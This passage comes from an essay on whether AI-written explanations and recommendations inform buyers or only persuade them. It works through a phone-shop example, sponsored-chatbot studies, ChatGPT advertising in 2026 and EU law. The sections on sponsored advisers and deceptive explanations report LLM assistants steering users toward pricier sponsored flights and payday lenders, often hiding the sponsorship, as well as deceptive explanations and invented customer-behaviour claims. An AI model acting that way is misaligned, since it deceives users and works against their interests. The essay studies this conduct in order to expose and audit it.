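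Some evidence points the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw the unfaithful explanations followed the AI. People may be harder to sway when they already have a view.

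Even so, Eiband and colleagues sensibly recommend including a group with empty explanations in every trial. If 40% of buyers accept phone A without an explanation, 55% with an empty one and 57% with a real one, the content of the explanation accounts for only 2 points of the 17-point increase.

### Designs that keep people from the reasons

A company can also write good explanations but present them so that few people benefit. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how this might happen by applying five known types of dark pattern to explanations. Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that tricks users for someone else's benefit.

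| Type | What it does to explanations | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people who want an explanation | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" also opens the advertisement |
| Obstruction | Makes the explanation hard to find or understand | The text runs to several pages of technical language |
| Sneaking | Uses the explanation for a hidden purpose | To explain one advertisement, the site displays several others |
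| Interface interference | Favours the settings the company prefers | Opening the explanation starts a countdown on a guaranteed price |
| Forced action | Makes people do something first | The shop gives its reasons only after the buyer has ordered |

Chromik and colleagues present this as a thought experiment and have no data on how common such designs are. Some of their examples are close to what companies have done. In one, an explanation opens with "This recommendation is based on factors such as…" and leaves out the sensitive factors. Similarly, the Facebook ad explanations that Andreou and colleagues audited named one characteristic and added that there might be other reasons.

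A before-and-after trial won't detect these designs if researchers show every participant the explanation. The shop also has to watch people use the real page, count how many open the explanation, and ask buyers afterwards to name the main drawback of the phone they chose.

### Persuasion by volume

LLMs make it easier to persuade people without informing them, because they can produce arguments faster than anyone can check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, typically for about 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics,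 prepared for about eight hours each and could earn large bonuses.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

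People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Asking buyers whether they learned something is therefore an unreliable way for a shop to check whether it informed them accurately.

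Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data fit several explanations of why a larger number of claims persuades people. A longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a given person. If so, a shop that gave more reasons would at least be helping buyers find the relevant one. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Ten true but trivial facts about phone A could then outweigh one about its battery. The shop can guard against this with its cut-off for small differences.

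Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring for political opinions but less so for purchases, because by then the buyer has paid. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

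The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade, so the results show what an assistant could do for a shop that gave it that instruction. An assistant told to inform might behave quite differently.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024), Danry and colleagues had 1,192 people judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI. Some received an honest explanation of the AI's verdict and others a deceptive one. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did, and misled people more than a wrong verdict without any explanation. Being a reflective thinker or distrusting AI didn't reliably protect people, but they did find an explanation less credible when its reasoning didn't support its conclusion.

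The last finding gives users some defence against bad logic, but none against sound reasoning from a false claim. If an assistant says that phone A has the best battery and concludes that it suits a traveller, the reasoning is fine even if the battery claim is false. The shop has to check such claims before the buyer reads them, because she probably can't check them herself.

### Steering people towards greener choices

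Companies may also use explanations to steer people for a good cause. Halimeh and colleagues asked 529 people to state their preferences and then choose an instant coffee or a hotel. Everyone saw four options that matched their preferences about equally well, but two also had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging or an official certificate. An LLM wrote the explanations, and people were randomly assigned to one of four versions.

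| What the explanation added about the two greener options | People who chose a greener option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| A plain statement of the environmental advantage | 54% |
| The good that the advantage does (framing) | 69% |
| What other customers choose (social norm) | 67% |

The plain statement had no significant effect on choices, although people found it more useful than explanations that left the environment out. Framing and social norms changed what people chose and made the decision feel easier. People in all four groups were about equally satisfied with their choice, so measuring satisfaction did not reveal that the framing had changed the decisions of roughly one person in six.

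The choices were hypothetical, so the effects on real purchases may differ. The greener options also carried a badge in every version except the first. The badge can't explain why framing worked better than the plain statement, since both had it.

Framing falls between showing people reasons and steering them. "Green Key certification" means little to someone who has never heard of it, so a sentence about what the certificate involves can give them a reason they would otherwise miss. But one of the framed explanations described a hotel's certificate as "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which seems exaggerated.

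A more serious problem is that the LLM had no data on other customers' behavior when it wrote the social-norm explanations. The researchers instructed it to describe what similar customers "actually did", but the prompt included only the user's preferences and the item's attributes. The LLM wrote, for example, that customers browsing similar coffees had "widely chosen" one for its packaging. The researchers' fact check found that 99.2% of the explanations were supported, but it covered only the environmental claims. A shop that copied this method could easily show users made-up claims about what other customers chose.

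Halimeh and colleagues argue that their method preserves people's autonomy because it leaves all the options open. On Klenk's account, leaving the options open isn't enough if the researchers chose the wording only for its effect on choices. The researchers acknowledge that others could use the same techniques against users' interests, and they call for openness about the intent to persuade.

Because the study measured how much participants cared about the environment, a better test would compare framing's effect on those who cared with its effect on those who didn't. Framing helped people choose by their own values if it mainly changed the choices of those who cared, but it was merely persuasive if it changed the choices of indifferent people just as much.

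### Following wrong advice

In decision support, over-reliance, or following a system's advice when it is wrong, is the usual sign that an explanation persuades without informing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also explained its predictions. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations didn't significantly reduce that harm, even though they marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used, which could have revealed the bias.

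An explanation can prevent over-reliance only if users can and do use it to check the advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with tasks such as solving a maze. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves. A phone shop could apply this by showing the measured battery life of all three phones next to its claim that B lasts longest. A buyer can check that claim in seconds, but a sentence about what the algorithm considered would help her little.

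This also seems to be what users want. For her thesis, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, Eiband (2019) and her colleagues analysed 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. Above all, reviewers wanted more control. When they wanted explanations, they mainly asked for information about the suggestion itself. Netflix users, for instance, wanted to know more about a film so they could judge it themselves rather than rely on a score for how well it matched their taste. Reviews come from people with something to complain about, so they may not represent all users.

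A trial has to count both the bad recommendations people accept and the good ones they reject. Suppose an explanation reduces the share of buyers who accept a phone that doesn't suit them from 40% to 25%, but also reduces the share who accept one that does from 80% to 65%. The explanation has made buyers warier, but no better at telling which phones suit them.

### Getting people to think before they accept

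Some designs reduce over-reliance by changing when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but didn't eliminate it.

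People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a shop that judged these designs by customer satisfaction would drop them. The designs mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard.

Another approach is to show people the evidence for and against each option and let them weigh it, without recommending one. Tim Miller proposes this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he argues that once people have seen a recommendation, they tend to consider only whether to accept it. Le and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) by asking people to estimate house prices. Those who saw evidence for and against each answer were more accurate, and relied less on wrong advice, than those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. However, they were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right.

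The phone shop can already list how A, B and C compare on battery, price and camera without recommending one. Some buyers, though, come to the shop because they don't want to compare phones. They might accept the extra work if there are only three, but with three hundred the shop has to make a shortlist, which is already a recommendation.

Software can also present its explanations as questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether the reasoning behind various statements was sound. An AI told some of them why the reasoning was sound or flawed. For others, it turned the explanation into a question about whether the conclusion followed. People who received questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning.

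A shop might ask a buyer who prefers A, "You said battery life matters most. Is A's camera worth a much shorter battery life to you?" This makes her weigh the camera against the battery life herself, but a leading question can steer her as much as a statement can. The shop should therefore also ask buyers who prefer B whether its longer battery life is worth a worse camera. It should save these questions for close or expensive decisions, because people who have to justify every purchase will shop elsewhere.

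### Patient decision aids

Medicine has by far the most experience testing whether reasons help people choose. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people choosing between treatments or deciding whether to have a screening test. It sets out the decision and the options, describes the benefits and harms of each, often as numbers out of 100 people, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. It is meant to prepare people for a conversation with a clinician or to guide that conversation, and it doesn't tell them what to choose.

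Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed these aids several times. The 2024 update, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Most trials compared an aid with usual care.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids |
|---|---|
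| Knowledge of the options, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the chances of benefit and harm | 1.94 times as likely |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |
| Length of the consultation, aid used beforehand | No clear difference |
| Length of the consultation, aid used during it | About 1.5 minutes longer |

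If 20 in 100 patients made an informed choice in line with their values under usual care, an aid with the average effect would raise the number to 35. This large improvement takes little extra time and comes from giving people reasons on both sides.

The evidence is limited because patients usually know whether they have received an aid, which can affect how they answer questionnaires. Researchers also measure values-based choice in different ways, and only 21 of the trials contributed to that result. The evidence is much stronger for what people know and how they decide than for whether they are healthier or happier afterwards.

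Decision aids clearly improve what patients know, but patients who use them regret their decisions about as often as those who don't. Regret may depend more on how the treatment turns out than on how well the patient chose, or the questionnaires may be too crude to detect a difference. Either way, a shop running the phone trial could miss a real improvement if it measured only regret. It could also miss steering like that which Halimeh and colleagues produced if it measured only satisfaction.

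A shop could use the combined measure instead, counting a purchase as a success if the buyer can name the phone's main drawback and the phone best fits her stated priorities. It should ask for those priorities before she reads any explanation, so that an explanation can't score well by changing them. The measure would still count it as a bad choice if she picked phone A because her sister owns one and can help her set it up, so the shop should also ask buyers who depart from its ranking why they did.

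## When the operator earns from the choice

A shop that ranks phones by fit earns less from each visitor than a shop that ranks by clicks times margin. In the invented figures, the shop earns €7.20 per visitor by recommending phone A and €2.40 by recommending phone B. Engineers can build a system that shows buyers honest reasons, but a manager who sees the difference in earnings can switch it off.

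Nys and Engelen (2022) argue in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture* that company goals are central to what makes such systems worrying. Companies design shops and feeds to serve their own commercial goals, spend heavily on getting the design right, and usually hide those goals. Klenk examines the means a company uses, but the company's goal usually explains why it chose them. Changing the means permanently therefore requires changing what the company earns from them.

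### What honesty costs, and when it pays

A shop can afford to earn less per visit if more customers come back. If every visitor returns with the same chance after each visit, then

total earnings per customer = earnings per visit / (1 − chance of returning).

If half its customers return after each purchase, a shop that recommends A earns 7.20 / 0.5 = €14.40 from each customer. A shop that recommends B would need 83% to return each time to earn the same. People buy a phone every few years, so it could take a decade to find out whether that many return.

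Some companies have gained by accepting a short-term loss, as Facebook and YouTube did with the quality checks that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google report that people who see poor advertisements click on fewer advertisements later. Google then halved the search advertising it showed on phones, and estimated that it would earn more in the long run.

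The delay can be long. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied the number of advertisements played to almost 35 million listeners on Pandora, an internet radio service. Each listener stayed at the same advertising level for 21 months. Listeners who heard more advertisements listened less, and the full effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

In other cases the loss never turned into a gain. The ticket marketplace StubHub showed some customers the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021) that customers who saw the fees late spent about 21% more. The effect persisted beyond the first purchase, even among experienced customers. Users kept on chronological feeds also continued to use the platforms less.

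These results suggest that forgoing short-term revenue is profitable in the long run when it prevents harm that users notice. People who are tired of advertisements listen less, and the company can eventually see this in its figures. But a buyer who chooses phone A without hearing about B's battery may be content and return to the same shop. The long-term commercial argument for honesty is therefore weakest for choices that people can't easily judge for themselves, which is also where explanations matter most.

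### Why publishing the rule isn't enough

One response is to let the shop earn what it likes but make it publish how it recommends. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, model a seller who commits to a rule for what to recommend. The buyer knows the rule, works out what a recommendation implies, and buys only if that is in her interest. Even so, the rule can leave her no better off than she would be without recommendations.

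Suppose 30 of every 100 products suit the buyer, and she buys a product only if there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her. Without advice the chance is 30%, so she buys nothing. If the seller recommended only the 30 suitable products, she would buy all of them. But the seller can also add unsuitable ones until the chance falls to exactly 50%. If it recommends a share x of the 70 unsuitable products, a recommended product suits her with probability

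30 / (30 + 70x).

This equals 50% when x = 3/7, which adds 30 unsuitable products.

A threshold of 50% means she loses as much from an unsuitable purchase as she gains from a suitable one, so the table counts these as −1 and +1.

| Seller's rule | Recommended | Bought | Suitable purchases | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every suitable product | 30 | 30 | 30 | +30 |
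| Every suitable product and three sevenths of the rest | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller doubles its sales, and the buyer is no better off than without advice, although nobody has lied to her or hidden anything. She follows the recommendations because ignoring them would do her no good either. (At exactly 50% she could go either way, and the model assumes that she buys. The seller could make sure of it by recommending slightly fewer unsuitable products.)

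In this model, the seller can recommend a share of products equal to the chance that a product suits the buyer divided by her threshold, the lowest chance at which she will buy. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. A pickier buyer who needs a 75% chance would get 40 recommendations per 100 products, 10 of them unsuitable. But she loses three times as much from each unsuitable purchase as she gains from a suitable one, so her total gain is still zero. If buyers differ and the seller can't tell them apart, some will benefit. A seller with detailed profiles can fit its rule to each buyer and keep that benefit.

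Publishing the rule also helps the shop. If the buyer suspected that the shop recommended every product, she would ignore its advice and buy nothing. An outside check that the shop follows its published rule would make its recommendations believable, but the rule could still be a bad one. The buyer lacks the facts that separate the 30 suitable products from the 30 unsuitable ones, such as measured battery life. A shop can publish its entire ranking formula without showing her any of these facts, which are her reasons for choosing one product over another.

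### Choosing the most favourable reading of true facts

Even a shop that publishes all the facts can choose which interpretation to offer its customers. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Schwartzstein and Sunderam study a persuader who can't change the data but can offer a story that explains the data. People accept the story if it fits the data better than the explanation they already had, and then act on it.

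Suppose six owners reviewed phone A's battery, one a month. The first four were disappointed and the last two were pleased. The plain reading is that about one owner in three likes the battery, in which case the chance of exactly this sequence is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)², or about 2%. The shop offers another reading, that an update after the fourth month fixed the battery. The sequence is what one would expect if the update had worked, so the shop's reading fits far better, even if the update did nothing. The buyer now expects a good battery, though the shop has shown her only genuine reviews.

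A story made up after the fact can fit almost any data, because its author has already seen the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that hearing the true explanation doesn't reliably protect people, since it may fit noisy data poorly. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably protect them either, because each persuader has to offer a story that fits better than the others, and the stories that fit best tend to leave people believing what they believed before they saw the data. Persuaders also do better when they can tell each person a different story in private, as a chat assistant can.

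The shop can guard against this by deciding how to interpret reviews before it sees them, much as it sets its cut-off for drawbacks in advance. It can also test its explanation on new data. If the update fixed the battery, the next six owners should be pleased too.

### When competition brings the facts out

Under some conditions, sellers reveal everything without being forced to. Grossman and Milgrom each worked out the argument in 1981. Suppose every phone maker can prove how long its battery lasts. The maker with the best battery will publish the figure. Buyers then assume that the silent makers have worse batteries, so the maker with the second-best battery publishes too, and so on down to the worst.

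This works only if proof is easy to provide, buyers know that the makers have the figures, and buyers treat silence as bad news. The last condition often fails. When Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), people with unfavourable information often withheld it, and their counterparts weren't suspicious enough of the silence.

Competition can help even trusting buyers if every false impression harms some seller who can disprove it, a condition that Milgrom and Roberts studied in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). B's maker has a reason to tell buyers about A's battery. But if all three phones lose security updates after two years, none of the makers gains by saying so. The shop doesn't either, because it earns a margin on any phone it sells and nothing when buyers keep their old one.

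### Advisers with a sponsor

Language models make these conflicts harder to see, because the same program picks the product and writes the argument for it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. In instructions that users don't see, the operator asked the model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model had to choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost roughly half as much.

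Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When models suggested a sponsored alternative to a user who had asked for a different airline, they seldom misstated facts, but many did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%.

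In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a search for lenders' names and terms such as "payday loan". The search can also pick up warnings, but a check of 30 answers suggested this seldom happened.

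The researchers also found a simple defence, which is for the user to ask for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations then fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's two, probably because a table puts the two prices side by side and makes recommending the more expensive flight harder to justify. This only works if the better option is on the list and users know to ask. The researchers don't expect comparison tools to solve the problem with payday lenders, where the whole category of product is harmful.

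Neither study involved real customers, and in both the operator had asked for the bias. The studies show how readily models comply with such a request, but they don't measure how often companies make one.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect on people. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's taste.

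| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to take them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

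Listing sponsored books first did little, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Labels made people better at spotting the promoted books. People also chose those books 5.7 points less often, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, people knew about the conflict of interest and mostly followed the advice anyway.

It is less clear that the chatbot harmed anyone. Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar, and those it had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. When people learned which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5% more gave theirs up, compared with about 1% in the search group. But the sponsored books were no worse on average, whereas a sponsor that pays to promote phone A is more likely to have a product that wouldn't sell on its merits.

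### Advertising in chat assistants in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. Google also sells advertisements in its AI answers, and Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reports that they are concentrated in clothing and electronics. Research cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's advertisements are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations, in 10–14% of sessions.

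OpenAI promises in its principles that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It labels advertisements and keeps them apart from the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while a separate one searches for advertisements that match the conversation. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model interprets what the user wants and the system holds an auction among advertisers.

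If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the labelled results on a search page than to the persuading chatbot in the experiment with books. But several changes in 2026 have narrowed the distance:

- The label has become harder to notice. It began as "sponsored" at the top of a shaded box, and by October the box had gone and the label stood off to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*.
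- In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". People who click on an advertisement can then talk to a chatbot that a business sponsors, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains. The promise about ChatGPT's own answers doesn't obviously cover what that chatbot tells them.
- In November OpenAI changed its description of shopping results, which are separate from advertisements. The old text said that ChatGPT selected products independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. The new text says only that the results aren't ads and that an explanation of the selection follows, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*.

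The new wording doesn't prove that partners now influence the results, but it drops a commitment that outsiders could have held OpenAI to.

The pressure to go further is likely to grow, because the advertisements don't yet sell much. Medianews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* reports on a working paper in which Kaiser and Schulze compared visits to online shops. A visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought in $0.89 on average, against $2.45 for one from a Google search advertisement. Of 87 companies that bought both kinds, 73 sold nothing through ChatGPT. Companies chose whether to advertise, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The experiment with books suggests that the advertisements would sell more if the assistant did the persuading. An OpenAI executive said in October that the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue.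 Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the good of humanity* points out that Facebook and Google once made similar pledges.

### Competing for the user's agent

People could use an agent that asks many shops on their behalf instead of trusting one company's assistant. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) simulated such a market using records of Amazon purchases, with language models in every role. A user's agent sends a request to six platforms. Each platform proposes one product with a short explanation, the agent ranks the best three, and the user buys one or none.

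The six platforms are split evenly among three policies. "Strict" platforms stress evidence and limitations, "Balanced" platforms weigh benefits against drawbacks, and "Exaggeration" platforms write confident, one-sided praise. None may invent facts about the product, so all of them could pass a simple fact check.

A third of the platforms exaggerated their claims, and these won 73–78% of the first places. The researchers then let the agent record whether each platform's claims had matched the user's experience after a purchase. This cut the exaggerators' share of first places to 36–41%. Users also bought the product that best matched their real history 5.8 percentage points more often.

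The record tracks the accuracy of claims rather than user satisfaction. In one case, a platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was made for bass and might sound different. The user disliked the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform kept its good record because its warning was correct. Such a record rewards a shop for mentioning drawbacks, which ordinary star ratings often fail to do.

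The agent also found suitable products far more often than a user who went to one platform. That mostly follows from the design, since the researchers' formula predicts 20% for one platform and about 87% for six. Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made it more likely that at least one proposed the matching product, but purchases of that product fell by 13 percentage points because more rivals competed for the same three places.

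Exaggeration mattered even more when every platform sold the same goods, as most phone shops do. Without records, exaggerators won 97.5% of the contests in which platforms with different policies proposed the same winning product.

The exaggerators' success depended on the ranking model. In one product category, their share when agents had no records ranged from 46% to 78% across four models. The platforms also never changed their policies, whereas a real shop could build up a good record on cheap cables and then exaggerate about a phone. An agent learns only from purchases, so it would learn very little from the few phones one person buys. Pooling records across users sped up the agents' early learning, which would help here, but someone would have to protect the pool from fake reports.

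### Changing what the operator earns

The remedies differ in how they change the operator's incentive.

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The operator earns from people who keep paying | It may also sell placements or make the free version worse |
| Separating ranking from sales | The people who rank gain nothing from a particular sale | Managers still choose the objective |
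| Fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty to the user | Disloyal advice can lead to damages | Users have to notice the disloyalty and prove it |
| An agent on the user's side | Shops gain by having a record of accurate claims | Shops can shut the agent out, and its maker can sell out |
| Outside audit | Breaking a promise risks exposure | Auditors need access, and their results go out of date |

Subscriptions reduce a company's need for advertisers, and ChatGPT's paid Plus and Pro plans carry no advertisements. But in the Pandora experiment, more advertising on the free service led more people to pay for the version without it, so a company that offers both can profit from making the free one annoying. Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them, and paying doesn't guarantee advice that serves the user. In December 2026 OpenAI gave Plus subscribers "dots", an assistant that suggests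 and buys things without being asked. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company is concentrating on the service for now and doesn't use information from it to target advertisements.

A shop can separate ranking from sales by hiding margins from the ranking team and paying the team the same whichever phone sells. It also has to change the ranking objective, because equal margins alone wouldn't be enough. If the phone shop earned €40 on every phone and still ranked by click rate times margin, A's click rate would keep it on top, with a score of €4.80 against €3.20 for B and €2.80 for C. Once it has changed the objective, the shop can sell labelled advertisements beside the ranking, as OpenAI says it does, though they will earn less than advertisements inside it.

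Fiduciary duties already bind doctors and lawyers, and the law professor Jack Balkin has proposed extending them to online companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that these companies also owe duties to their shareholders, and that a duty of loyalty makes little sense for a business built on advertising. Such a duty fits an assistant that gives individual advice better than it fits a feed. There is some evidence from finance that it works. Egan, Ge and Tang found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022) that sales of high-fee variable annuities fell by 52% after the US government moved in 2016 to impose a fiduciary duty on advisers who sell retirement products.

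An agent on the user's side would change shops' incentives most directly, because exaggeration would lose them future sales. It could also ask for a comparison table every time, so users wouldn't have to know to ask for one. But it needs access to the shops. Amazon advertises on ChatGPT while blocking OpenAI's software from reading its site, and Walmart admits Meta's shopping agent only through a gateway it controls, according to Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*. The agent's maker also has to resist selling places in its recommendations. Users would probably have to pay for the agent themselves, so it would have the same limits as subscriptions.

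Most of these remedies depend on someone being able to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't tell whether training has biased an assistant's answers towards a product. Outsiders could still test part of the promise. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions from many free accounts, with advertisements on and off, and compare how often each product comes first. OpenAI would need to explain any difference larger than chance.

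This test would miss any bias that affects both groups, such as training that rewards the model when people buy. To find that, an auditor would need to see the instructions and the training objective. The auditor would also have to publish the exact test code. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight experiment from its written description, one faulty setting lowered the measured rate of sponsored recommendations from roughly 65% to 4.7%. An honest auditor who made the same mistake could give a biased system a clean report.

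## What the law requires a system to explain

Outsiders can hold a company to its explanations more easily if the law requires them. Several EU laws do, but most require only a general description of the ranking. A few require the selection reason in an individual case. Of the main rules, only the one on investment advice requires the user's reason.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms where people post or sell things, such as social networks and marketplaces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the MiFID II directive covers investment services.

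| Rule | Whom it binds | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms | A ban on deceptive interfaces, but no explanation |
| DSA, Article 26 | Online platforms with advertisements | The main selection reasons for each advertisement |
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms | General parameters |
| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | An option without profiling, but no explanation |
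| Consumer law on ranking | Sites that search several sellers' products | General parameters, and labels on paid placement |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI | A ban on harmful manipulation, but no explanation |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Companies that make important decisions by software alone | The selection reason in the individual case |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use high-risk AI in certain fields | The main elements of the individual decision |
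| MiFID II, Article 25(6) | Investment advisers | The user's reason |

Much of this doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own phones, because it isn't an online platform and the consumer rule on ranking covers only searches across several sellers. The shop still mustn't mislead its customers. But suppose it becomes a marketplace where dealers sell the three phones, and the €60, €30 and €20 are its commissions.

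### A notice that looks compliant

Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. They don't have to list every parameter, as Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out. Consumer law requires similar information about search results, within easy reach of the results page. A marketplace that ranks phones by clicks times commission might write:

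> We order phones mainly by how likely they are to interest you, based on what you and other customers have viewed. We also consider our commission, which pays for the service. You can sort by price instead.

This notice looks compliant, but "mainly" is wrong for phones A and B. A's predicted click rate is 1.5 times B's, while its commission is twice B's, so commission does more to put A ahead. An accurate notice would mention commission first. Readers can't tell which version is true because neither contains figures.

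Even the accurate notice would be the same for every buyer. A buyer who cares most about the battery wouldn't learn from it that the marketplace earns €60 on A, that A has the worst battery of the three, or that B suits her better.

Pinsent Masons notes that a separate EU regulation requires platforms to tell businesses, including the dealers, how they are ranked, purely to protect those businesses. A dealer who learns that clicks affect the ranking may take better photographs of phone A to attract clicks without offering a phone with a better battery.

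Article 26 of the DSA requires a more individual explanation for advertisements. Platforms must tell each person who sees an advertisement the main parameters used to target it. But a company can still choose to disclose an uninformative parameter, as Facebook did before the DSA when it named only the most common of an advertiser's targeting criteria.

Regulators have begun to enforce these duties. In June 2025 the European Commission made promises by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some about the transparency of its recommenders.

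### A ranking without profiling

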